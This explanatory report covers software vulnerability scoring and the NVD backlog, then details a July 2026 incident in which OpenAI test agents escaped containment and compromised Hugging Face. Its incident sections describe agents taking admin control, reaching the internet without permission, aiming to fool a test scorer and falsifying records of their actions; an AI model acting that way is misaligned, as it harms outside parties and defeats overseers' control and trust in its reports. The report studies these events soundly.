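In August 2023 a bug in curl, a program for transferring data, appeared on the CVE list as CVE-2020-19909. The NVD scored it at 9.8, and curl's developers, who had fixed the bug in 2019, had to argue against the score. A user can tell curl how many seconds to wait before it retries a failed transfer, and curl multiplies this number by 1,000 to get milliseconds. Before the fix, curl waited for the wrong length of time if the result was too large for the computer's number format.

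On a system with 32-bit numbers, the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, or about 25 days. The bug affects only someone who asks curl to wait longer than that. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, publicly objected that this was not a security problem and asked MITRE to reject the entry. MITRE kept it, arguing that very frequent retries could in theory overload another system, but marked it as disputed. The NVD lowered its score to 3.3.

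A score of 9.8 means that an outsider can attack over the network, without a password or anyone's help, and can read, alter and block everything the component handles. A score of 3.3 means that the attacker works locally, needs a user to act, and can cause only a minor interruption. Between the two scores, the NVD changed five of the eight inputs. An analyst who sees only the words "integer overflow" may assume the worst, because such errors sometimes let attackers take over a program.

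The label "disputed" means that the vendor or another authority questions whether the vulnerability is valid. The entry and its score stay in place. "Rejected" means that nobody should use the entry any more, for example because it duplicates another, the numbering authority assigned it by mistake or the requester withdrew it. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, a rejected entry remains on the list so that users can see it is invalid. The NVD then removes the score and all other data except the description, but it keeps a public log of changes for every entry.

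These labels resemble the amended and nullified reports in drug safety, but CVE has no label between them for a flaw that is real but badly overrated. The curl developers could only ask for a new score. In January 2024 their project became a numbering authority, which gives it more control over entries about its own software. This role also lets the developers judge flaws in their own code, so a second opinion remains useful.

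### How often raters disagree

Wunder and colleagues tested whether people who use CVSS at work give the same flaw the same score. They asked 196 users to each score four vulnerabilities from written descriptions. The participants disagreed about the attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for very common types of flaw. Work experience and knowledge of the CVSS documents explained less of the disagreement than problems with the inputs did.

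Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. The share of all ratings that changed could be lower, because each person rated several flaws. For example, if each of four ratings had an independent 25% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one. Even a 25% chance that the same expert picks a different severity word for the same description is high. The 59 were volunteers, so they may not be typical.

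An assessment took about five minutes on average, and 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documentation. About 85% found the system inconsistent, but 80% considered it useful.

In a stricter test by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, three cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two of them assessing each one. The two chose the same answers for all eight inputs on only 8 of 69 flaws (12%), and the office found similar inconsistency when it used an AI model. The office reported this as a 12% consistency rate for severity scores, but two raters can choose different answers and still arrive at the same score or severity label. If they agreed independently on each input 76% of the time, they would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time. NIST also objected that its analysts get several months of training and that a colleague checks every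 score.

A disagreement about one input can matter a great deal, as these calculations from the formula show:

| Flaw | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy attack over the network, with total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | 9.8 | Critical |
| Same, but another person must click something | 8.8 | High |
| Same as the first, but the attack needs conditions outside the attacker's control | 8.1 | High |
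| Same as the first, but the attacker needs administrator rights | 7.2 | High |
| Same as the first, but the damage spreads to other components | 10.0 | Critical |

The formula itself adds much less error. To build it, FIRST's experts sorted real vulnerabilities into five severity levels, chose a range of scores for each level and looked for an equation that put each vulnerability in the right range. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) checked the formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. They used the 66 most common of the 2,592 possible combinations of answers, enough to cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared the severity of these combinations, and the researchers merged their judgements by a voting method.

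The official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' judgements. By comparison, changing one answer about user interaction moves the score in the table by a full point. An organisation that wants more consistent ratings should therefore work on clearer questions and better information rather than a better equation. The study shows that the formula reflects what its maintainers think, but it did not test whether flaws with higher scores go on to do more damage.

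Vendors and the NVD also often disagree on scores. In *Who to Trust?*, Baines examined 120,000 scored entries in the NVD. Almost 25,000 had scores from both NIST and a vendor, and the two scores differed in 56% of those cases. NIST gave one flaw a 9.1 and Microsoft gave it a 7.5, with no explanation of the difference.

Baines compared how often the main and secondary scores were wrong, using two types of web attack that always need a victim to do something, such as open a page. The main score, which almost always came from NIST, was wrong about user interaction in 1.1% of cases, and the secondary score was wrong in 15%. NIST makes serious errors too. It scored a flaw in the server tool Webmin at 9.8 although the attacker has to log in first, and Baines says the score should have been 7.2. VulnCheck, the company that published this analysis, maintains a list of corrected scores for its users,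 so it has an interest in finding errors, but anyone can repeat the check.

NIST's analysts seem to apply the scoring rules more carefully, but vendors know more about their own software. A practical reason to keep both scores is that users can at least see that a rating is uncertain.

### Forecasts and records of attacks

A company needs more than a severity score to decide what to fix first, even if the score is perfectly consistent. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, and roughly half of the flaws that the NVD has rated are high or critical. If those shares hold for all flaws, a company that fixes everything rated high or critical will fix at least 35 flaws for each one that attackers use. Two other sources of information help narrow the list without changing the base score.

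The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, gives the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates it from data such as the type of flaw, the age of the entry and whether attack code is public, and FIRST updates the figures every day. A flaw's EPSS figure can therefore jump from 1% to 60% when someone publishes a working attack, while its base score stays at 7.5.

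This separates likelihood from severity, which the triage example also requires. But people can easily mistake a low EPSS figure for an assurance of safety. If a company has 500 unfixed flaws, each with a 2% probability, it should expect attackers somewhere to try to exploit about ten of them within a month. The figure also doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do or whether it would target that company.

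CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. Federal civilian agencies must fix them, generally within two weeks. A listing is much stronger evidence than a forecast, but it can come late. CISA added the second Log4j flaw in May 2023, so a company that waited for the listing would have been unprotected for more than 16 months after Apache raised the flaw's score to 9.0.

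| Measure | What it describes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Potential harm if an attack succeeds | When a rater corrects an input |
| EPSS | Probability of an attempted attack in the next 30 days | Daily |
| KEV | Whether attackers have used the flaw | When CISA confirms an attack |

AI incident reports could use the same separation. A dangerous fault in a widely used model might keep the same severity rating for months while a separate field recorded the first known misuse. Readers would then know that the danger had become more urgent without wondering whether the original rating was wrong.

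### The NVD falls behind

Until early 2024, the NVD gave nearly every flaw an independent score. Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* shows that the NVD scored over 90% of the entries published in early 2024 but only about an eighth of those published by mid-2026. Most of the entries the NVD didn't score still have a score from whoever reported them.

The share of new entries that the NVD scored fell from 90% to an eighth as the number of new entries tripled, so the NVD must have scored fewer than half as many flaws each month as before. Poleg says the monthly number stayed roughly the same, but then the share would have fallen only to about 30%. Much of this reduction was probably deliberate. In June 2025 NIST began to skip flaws that already had a score from someone else, although the inspectors found that its analysts still rescored some of them in December.

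NIST's work nearly stopped in February 2024, when a contract for analysts lapsed. NIST hired a new contractor in May and said it would clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST has never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. CISA's scoring programme started during the same period, and the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

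NIST was also slow to process some flaws that attackers were already using. Between February 2024 and December 2025, 226 flaws that still needed analysis joined the KEV catalog. NIST failed to process 34% of them within one weekday, the time that the inspectors considered reasonable.

On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every entry. It had processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen 263% since 2020. At a conference that day, NIST's Harold Booth said of the growing number of reports that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

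NIST now gives priority to flaws in the KEV catalog, which it aims to analyze within one business day, and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that an executive order defines as critical. It still lists all other flaws, including most of the old backlog, but doesn't schedule them for analysis. Users can request an analysis by email, and NIST will do it if it has the staff.

NIST has made two further changes that affect how provisional scores get corrected. It no longer routinely adds its own score if the numbering authority has supplied one. It also used to reanalyse every modified entry, but now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects its data. Under these rules, a vendor's low first score for an obscure product may stay in the database for years, even after the description has changed. The NVD does mark such an entry "Modified After Enrichment",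 so readers can tell that the analysis may be out of date.

The inspectors had recommended less scoring by NIST, partly because their own test showed that scores depend on who assigns them. They estimated that NIST could put about $800,000 to better use over two years. But if raters disagree so often, a single score is less reliable, and dropping the second score mainly hides the disagreement. NIST argued that submitters might give biased scores, and the inspectors replied that it had provided no evidence. Baines's comparison suggests a simpler problem, that many submitters make mistakes a basic software check would catch.

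### Flaws found by AI

The inspectors projected in May 2026 that the year's CVE total would pass 60,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it passed 100,000 on 13 November by VulnCheck's count. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says that most of the recent flaws were found with AI. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that a group of notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high and critical flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos. Anthropic runs its own search programme, but VulnCheck had credited the company with only 442 entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's flaws. Many other researchers and companies also use AI tools to search code. NIST has not published the share of flaws found with AI, but its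 *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) confirms that AI-aided discovery adds to the workload of its vulnerability database.

Attacks have also increased, though probably not as fast as the number of known flaws. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at a steady 1.4%, which would mean about 1,400 of this year's flaws, so the two companies must count exploitation very differently. By either count, a team of fixed size has more harmless flaws to sort through for each dangerous one than it can handle.

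Some of the new entries describe flaws that don't exist. The security company JFrog examined 55 entries that came from one page on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that AI had invented 54 of them. One entry had a score of 10, and the false entries reached the NVD, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. The formula produces a precise score for any eight answers, whether or not the flaw exists. Someone has to check that the flaw exists before scoring it, and the NVD has the least time for this work.

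NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes AI tools that the agency is building to help its analysts, including one called V-etalon. NIST has also asked the public how to modernise the database, including whether current severity scoring systems are sufficient for an AI-driven environment, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). Comments closed on 13 October 2026. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA published its own framework for better CVE data in September.

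AI could score flaws faster than NIST's contractors, and it could catch simple contradictions, such as a user interaction rating of "none" for a web attack that needs a victim's click. But it may not solve the problem of missing information. No rater working from Apache's first description of the second Log4j flaw could have confirmed that it allowed code execution, because someone had to attack the software to find out.

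## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to find the limit of their abilities. Hundreds of copies of two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. No person directed the individual steps. The copies entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

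Neither company placed this incident on a severity scale, although software flaws are scored with a published formula. Tracing how the stated severity changed therefore requires comparing the companies' public statements. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first. OpenAI (2026) published its own statement five days later and afterwards added updates to the same page. Hugging Face then published a detailed reconstruction, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) traced later corrections to that reconstruction. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report. METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, an outside review by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research.

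| Date | Source | Stated scope | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | A "limited set" of internal datasets and several credentials | Customer impact still under assessment; AI model unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI | An "unprecedented" incident, caused by OpenAI's own models | "Preliminary findings" |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions; test solutions in five customer datasets | Covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover |
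| 28 July | OpenAI | Four accounts on four other services as well; nothing else as severe | "Based on our review to date" |
| After 27 July | Hugging Face's corrections, from Dubach | Four and a half days in all, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face; a provider's customer, not the provider, ran the outside system that the models used | Less sure what the five datasets contained |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Code run on 41 Hugging Face production workers (units that process datasets); four private code repositories downloaded | Key findings checked with outside advisers |
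| 26 August | METR | About 1,200 agents on a shared message board, roughly 700 of them attacking Hugging Face | Lists gaps in the data and possible errors |

### Upward revisions, new details and corrected errors

Some of these changes showed that the incident was more severe than earlier statements had indicated. Hugging Face had described access to a "limited set" of datasets, but by late August the account also included administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and credentials for its messaging platform. The notice of 16 July mentioned that the attacker had reached several internal clusters, so a security specialist would have expected more than a few datasets, but most other readers probably relied on the word "limited".

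The number of outside parties also rose. On 21 July OpenAI named only Hugging Face as a victim, and a week later it added the four other accounts. The agents had used two of them to support the attack and had only read data in the other two. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, treated this as an increase in the number of affected organisations. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) mentioned only a second account in its headline on the day OpenAI reported four.

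The largest upward revision concerned OpenAI's own systems. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff disclosed that agents had also gained administrator control of a cluster in the company's research environment (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it was still checking customer data, so its finding eleven days later about five customer datasets was not an upward revision.

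METR's count of 700 agents did not mean that the attack had done more damage to Hugging Face than first reported. In July, Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) described "two autonomous OpenAI agents". A month later, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the scope was "much larger than previously believed". The earlier figure was the number of models, while METR counted agents, which are running copies of a model. Hugging Face had written from the start that the attack came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and its count of recorded actions hardly changed, from more than 17,000 on 16 July to about 17,600.

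The number of agents does affect potential harm. METR concluded that by sharing discoveries and dividing up work, the agents reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached. They also had enough access to change parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. Nothing in that account suggests that a safeguard forced them to. Their use of simulations is more like the nurse happening to walk past in the triage case than like a safeguard, so it should not lower the rating. Some safeguards did work. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 attempts to reach stored credentials and keys, although the agents still read one file that held 136 keys.

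Other changes corrected mistakes. The reconstruction of 27 July described the contents of the five datasets as "challenge solutions". By 3 August, when Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quoted it, the text said the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the test. The number of datasets stayed at five, so the revision changed Hugging Face's confidence but not the severity.

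The mistake about the third party could have driven customers away from an uninvolved company. The agents launched the attack from a program running on the cloud service Modal, and early reports gave the impression that they had broken into Modal. According to Modal, one of its customers had put the program online without a login, and the agents never got beyond that customer's container.

Hugging Face also had to clarify how long the attack lasted. Its recovered record covers about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but the agents were inside its systems for only the last two and a half. The Washington Examiner confused the two periods and reported that an agent had spent two and a half days in the system before carrying out the 17,600 actions. Hugging Face needs the shorter period to work out which of its records the agents could have seen. OpenAI needs a longer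 period than either, because its agents had first reached the internet without permission in May.

The accounts of the agents' purpose changed too. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" pointed to a search for test solutions, and Hugging Face agreed. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their message board, days before the attack. They believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the search for solutions a primary driver but also describes the agents' worry about scoring. The agents' purpose does not affect realised harm, but it matters when rating potential harm, because agents that want to fool a scorer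 have a reason to falsify records of what they did.

### Nine days to recognise its own models

OpenAI did not connect its test with the intrusion until 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If it had found that name by 17 July, which is unclear, a fuller exchange between the companies that day could have settled the matter.

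The delay probably made the incident worse. The agents took control of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, which they probably could not have done if OpenAI had stopped the tests on 17 July. Once OpenAI knew, it disclosed its involvement within a day.

OpenAI's staff had also seen warning signs long before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
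- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

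The advice of 27 June was in effect a severity rating that was too low. The staff who gave it knew that agents were passing messages and using the service to reach other parts of the network. They apparently did not know that agents had taken administrator control on 26 June, because responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. The leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI rated each event on its own and did not recognise that the events formed a series, much as PAGER underestimated the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye by treating them separately.

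OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame it deserves for not responding sooner. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter summary says that they "should have".

OpenAI also states that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the system's ability to detect this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so the monitor could perform less well on a different kind of incident.

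### What each author could have known

Hugging Face's first notice has held up well. The company published it three days after cutting off the agents, separated what it had established from what it was still checking, and advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution. Its statement that its published software was clean has also held up. The agents changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a release.

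"At least" would have been safer than "limited", because the investigation was unfinished and Hugging Face knew only the minimum extent of the incident. Hugging Face also considered too few explanations for the attacker. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an openly available model without any, and neither description fitted a developer's own test.

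On 21 July, OpenAI had known of the connection for only a day. It marked its findings as preliminary and wrote that the models "included" the two it described, which left open whether others were involved. But it gave no usable severity rating. It called the incident "unprecedented", and an unprecedented event can be mild. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Neither "unprecedented" nor "significant" has a written definition that would let a reader compare this incident with the next one.

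OpenAI's statement was less reliable about the company's own conduct. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but that alert concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which the August report treats as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected the Hugging Face intrusion by itself. OpenAI also wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated" environment, although its staff had known since 5 July that agents had taken over a service in that environment.

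The update of 28 July comes closest to a severity rating. OpenAI wrote that it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion, which it called a platform-level compromise. But agents had gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July, and OpenAI's responders knew this. Early on 20 July, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they soon began rebuilding the cluster.

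OpenAI may have meant only harm to other companies, since the next point in the update is about outside services. The statement was defensible if so, but if it covered all activity, the severity it gave was too low given what OpenAI already knew. Readers could not tell which OpenAI meant until the Black Hat talk eight days later. Separate ratings for harm to outsiders and loss of control over the developer's own systems would have removed the ambiguity.

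Two other disclosures fit the July statement better than they first seem to. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also exceeded their limits in tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Irregular, a security company. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, and the institute did so on 3 August, so OpenAI could not have known of either case on 28 July. Both cases were also much smaller than the Hugging Face incident. The institute found two unsanctioned actions by an OpenAI model, and Irregular found that a model had broken into one real website, which the model had treated as part of the exercise.

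### Dated updates and edits in place

OpenAI added dated updates to the top of its original post on 28 and 29 July and left the older text below. Readers can see, for instance, that OpenAI called the model a "pre-release model" on 21 July and an "internal-only research prototype" a week later. The updates don't mark which earlier sentences they replace, so readers have to work that out themselves.

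Hugging Face edited its reconstruction in place. Forlini wrote on 29 July that it had "quietly updated" the passage about Modal. Dubach is less critical, because Hugging Face keeps a public history of each edit and its date. Both descriptions are fair. The history is useful to researchers, but few people who read the page on 27 July would think to check it, and at least one site that had copied an excerpt kept the old wording about "challenge solutions". A dated note beside the changed sentence would have reached more of those readers.

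### The limits of the outside review

The three reviewers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps, and the number of transcripts (records of one agent's actions and reasoning) they could read rose from about 285 to about 1,300.

OpenAI restricted the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. That excluded the activity in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. The seven agreed questions were about how the agents behaved and why. The review did not cover how far the compromise extended, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how OpenAI had investigated.

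METR's review is therefore strong evidence about the agents' conduct, but it does not verify the actual harm. Figures such as the count of 41 workers come from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting reviewers, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

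Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, often millions of tokens (word fragments), so the reviewers gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model missed a large amount of data for a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

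METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases it found were small tests.

The headline counts of 1,200 and 700 are probably still about right. The reviewers picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about four percentage points at that level, so missing agents are unlikely to change the 1,200 by much. The 700 is less certain because it depends on what counts as taking part, and some agents may have joined only briefly. Definitions made a bigger difference to estimates of how many agents were interested in falsifying their transcripts. By a narrow test, at least 20% showed clear interest, while earlier estimates with looser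 criteria came to around 50%.

### OpenAI's position and its critics

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that it should never have happened. It stresses that no human directed the agents, that its customers' data was unaffected and that the models ran without the protections in its public products. In later tests with the standard ChatGPT setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about internal testing, where the incident began and where developers remove protections on purpose.

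Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR reviewers, goes further in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Dubach is more cautious and points out that one unusual test with reduced safeguards can't show how often agents will behave this way.

Much of the criticism was about how slowly the facts came out. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after a thorough review. Forlini contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction with the seven bullet points that OpenAI released at about the same time. OpenAI's full report came 36 days after its first statement. Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*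 that it still left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents. METR partly filled that gap by reporting that the instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

Some of the wait was reasonable, because OpenAI was still learning about the incident while METR's reviewers were on site, and an early report might have needed many corrections. But OpenAI could have disclosed the compromise of its own cluster before finishing its investigation, since its responders were already repairing the cluster on 20 July.

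The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law, and argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Intent matters to a prosecutor, but a severity rating should be the same whoever owns the model. Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident is a separate question. According to SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face has called for a rule requiring companies to disclose the records of their agents' actions.

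## What AI reporting laws ask for first and what they ask for later

California officials concluded that the Hugging Face incident was not serious enough to fall under the state's AI reporting law, but OpenAI reported it to the European Union. The California and EU laws set different thresholds for the level of harm or type of event that a company must report.

A company has to compare an incident with the threshold before anyone knows how much harm it has caused. In effect, the company makes a first severity rating with only two levels, usually without outside help. The main laws compare as follows:

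| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious incident" with a likely link to the system | "Serious incident", including serious cybersecurity breaches under a voluntary code | "Critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Incomplete first report | Allowed | Allowed | A short statement is enough |
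| Updates | A complete report, with no deadline | Every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional |
| Outside check | National authority must act within seven days | AI Office may demand information or test the model | State office must review the report |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

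- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank emergency patients or select job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report an incident once it has established at least a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several member states.

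The provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that might obscure the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. To do that, it has to judge how serious the risk is, but Article 73 gives it no severity scale.

These rules allow much more uncertainty about the cause than about the harm. In the triage case, the provider would have to report the first patient even though the infection might have got worse in any queue. It would not have to report that up to 1,540 other patients may have been ranked wrongly, because nobody has yet found harm to any of them.

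The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) states that a provider should file an initial report if it still doesn't know by the two-day deadline whether a disruption to critical infrastructure is irreversible. For example, if an AI system corrupts a bank's transaction records, the disruption counts as irreversible only if nobody can reliably restore them, and engineers may need weeks to find that out. The draft also states that a provider "should" file an incomplete report when necessary to meet a deadline, whereas the Act says only that it "may".

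This is a sound way to handle a provisional rating, because the provider reports first and settles the severity later. But the draft applies it only to irreversibility. For fundamental rights, the draft would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, and a provider may not learn the scale until after it knows everything else about the incident.

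The draft defines serious harm to health fairly broadly. It includes a longer hospital stay or unplanned treatment to prevent a life-threatening illness, so even the temporary harm on the first day of the triage case could qualify. But if the triage model were legally a medical device, Article 73 would require the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### Whether Article 73 is in force

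Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not yet cover any systems. An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), it kept the Act's general start date of 2 August, except for provisions with their own dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new texts and shows that Article 73 has no date of its own.

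The rules that define a high-risk system are among them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. A provider can hardly have a duty to report on high-risk systems before the law classifies any system as high-risk, so the amendment has postponed the duty in practice, though not explicitly.

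Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because a system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the triage hospitals were private and bought their model in 2026, its provider might never have to report under Article 73.

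### General-purpose models in the EU

OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face incident would come from a different part of the Act. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) explains that the Commission gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face incident happened three weeks earlier.

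The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

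The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model played a part in the incident, so a developer that is slow to recognise its own models gets a later deadline. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have run out on 25 July. If OpenAI had filed that day, its first update would have been due by 22 August, four days before it published its technical report. If the five days had started when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, they would have run out on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

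The code comes closest to the practice in drug safety, where a company must keep correcting its first report. But critics object that the template for these reports doesn't show whether a report is provisional or final, so an official with two reports on the same incident would have to compare their contents to tell which is which. Drug companies avoid this problem by using a single case number and a field for amendments.

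The AI Office can check what a developer tells it. It may request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and the Commission can fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office may test the model itself. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

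But these powers are optional. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation of any incident or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### California's four types of incident

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

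- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or copies them out without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
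- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the rule on deception covers potential harm by itself. The other three need realised harm.

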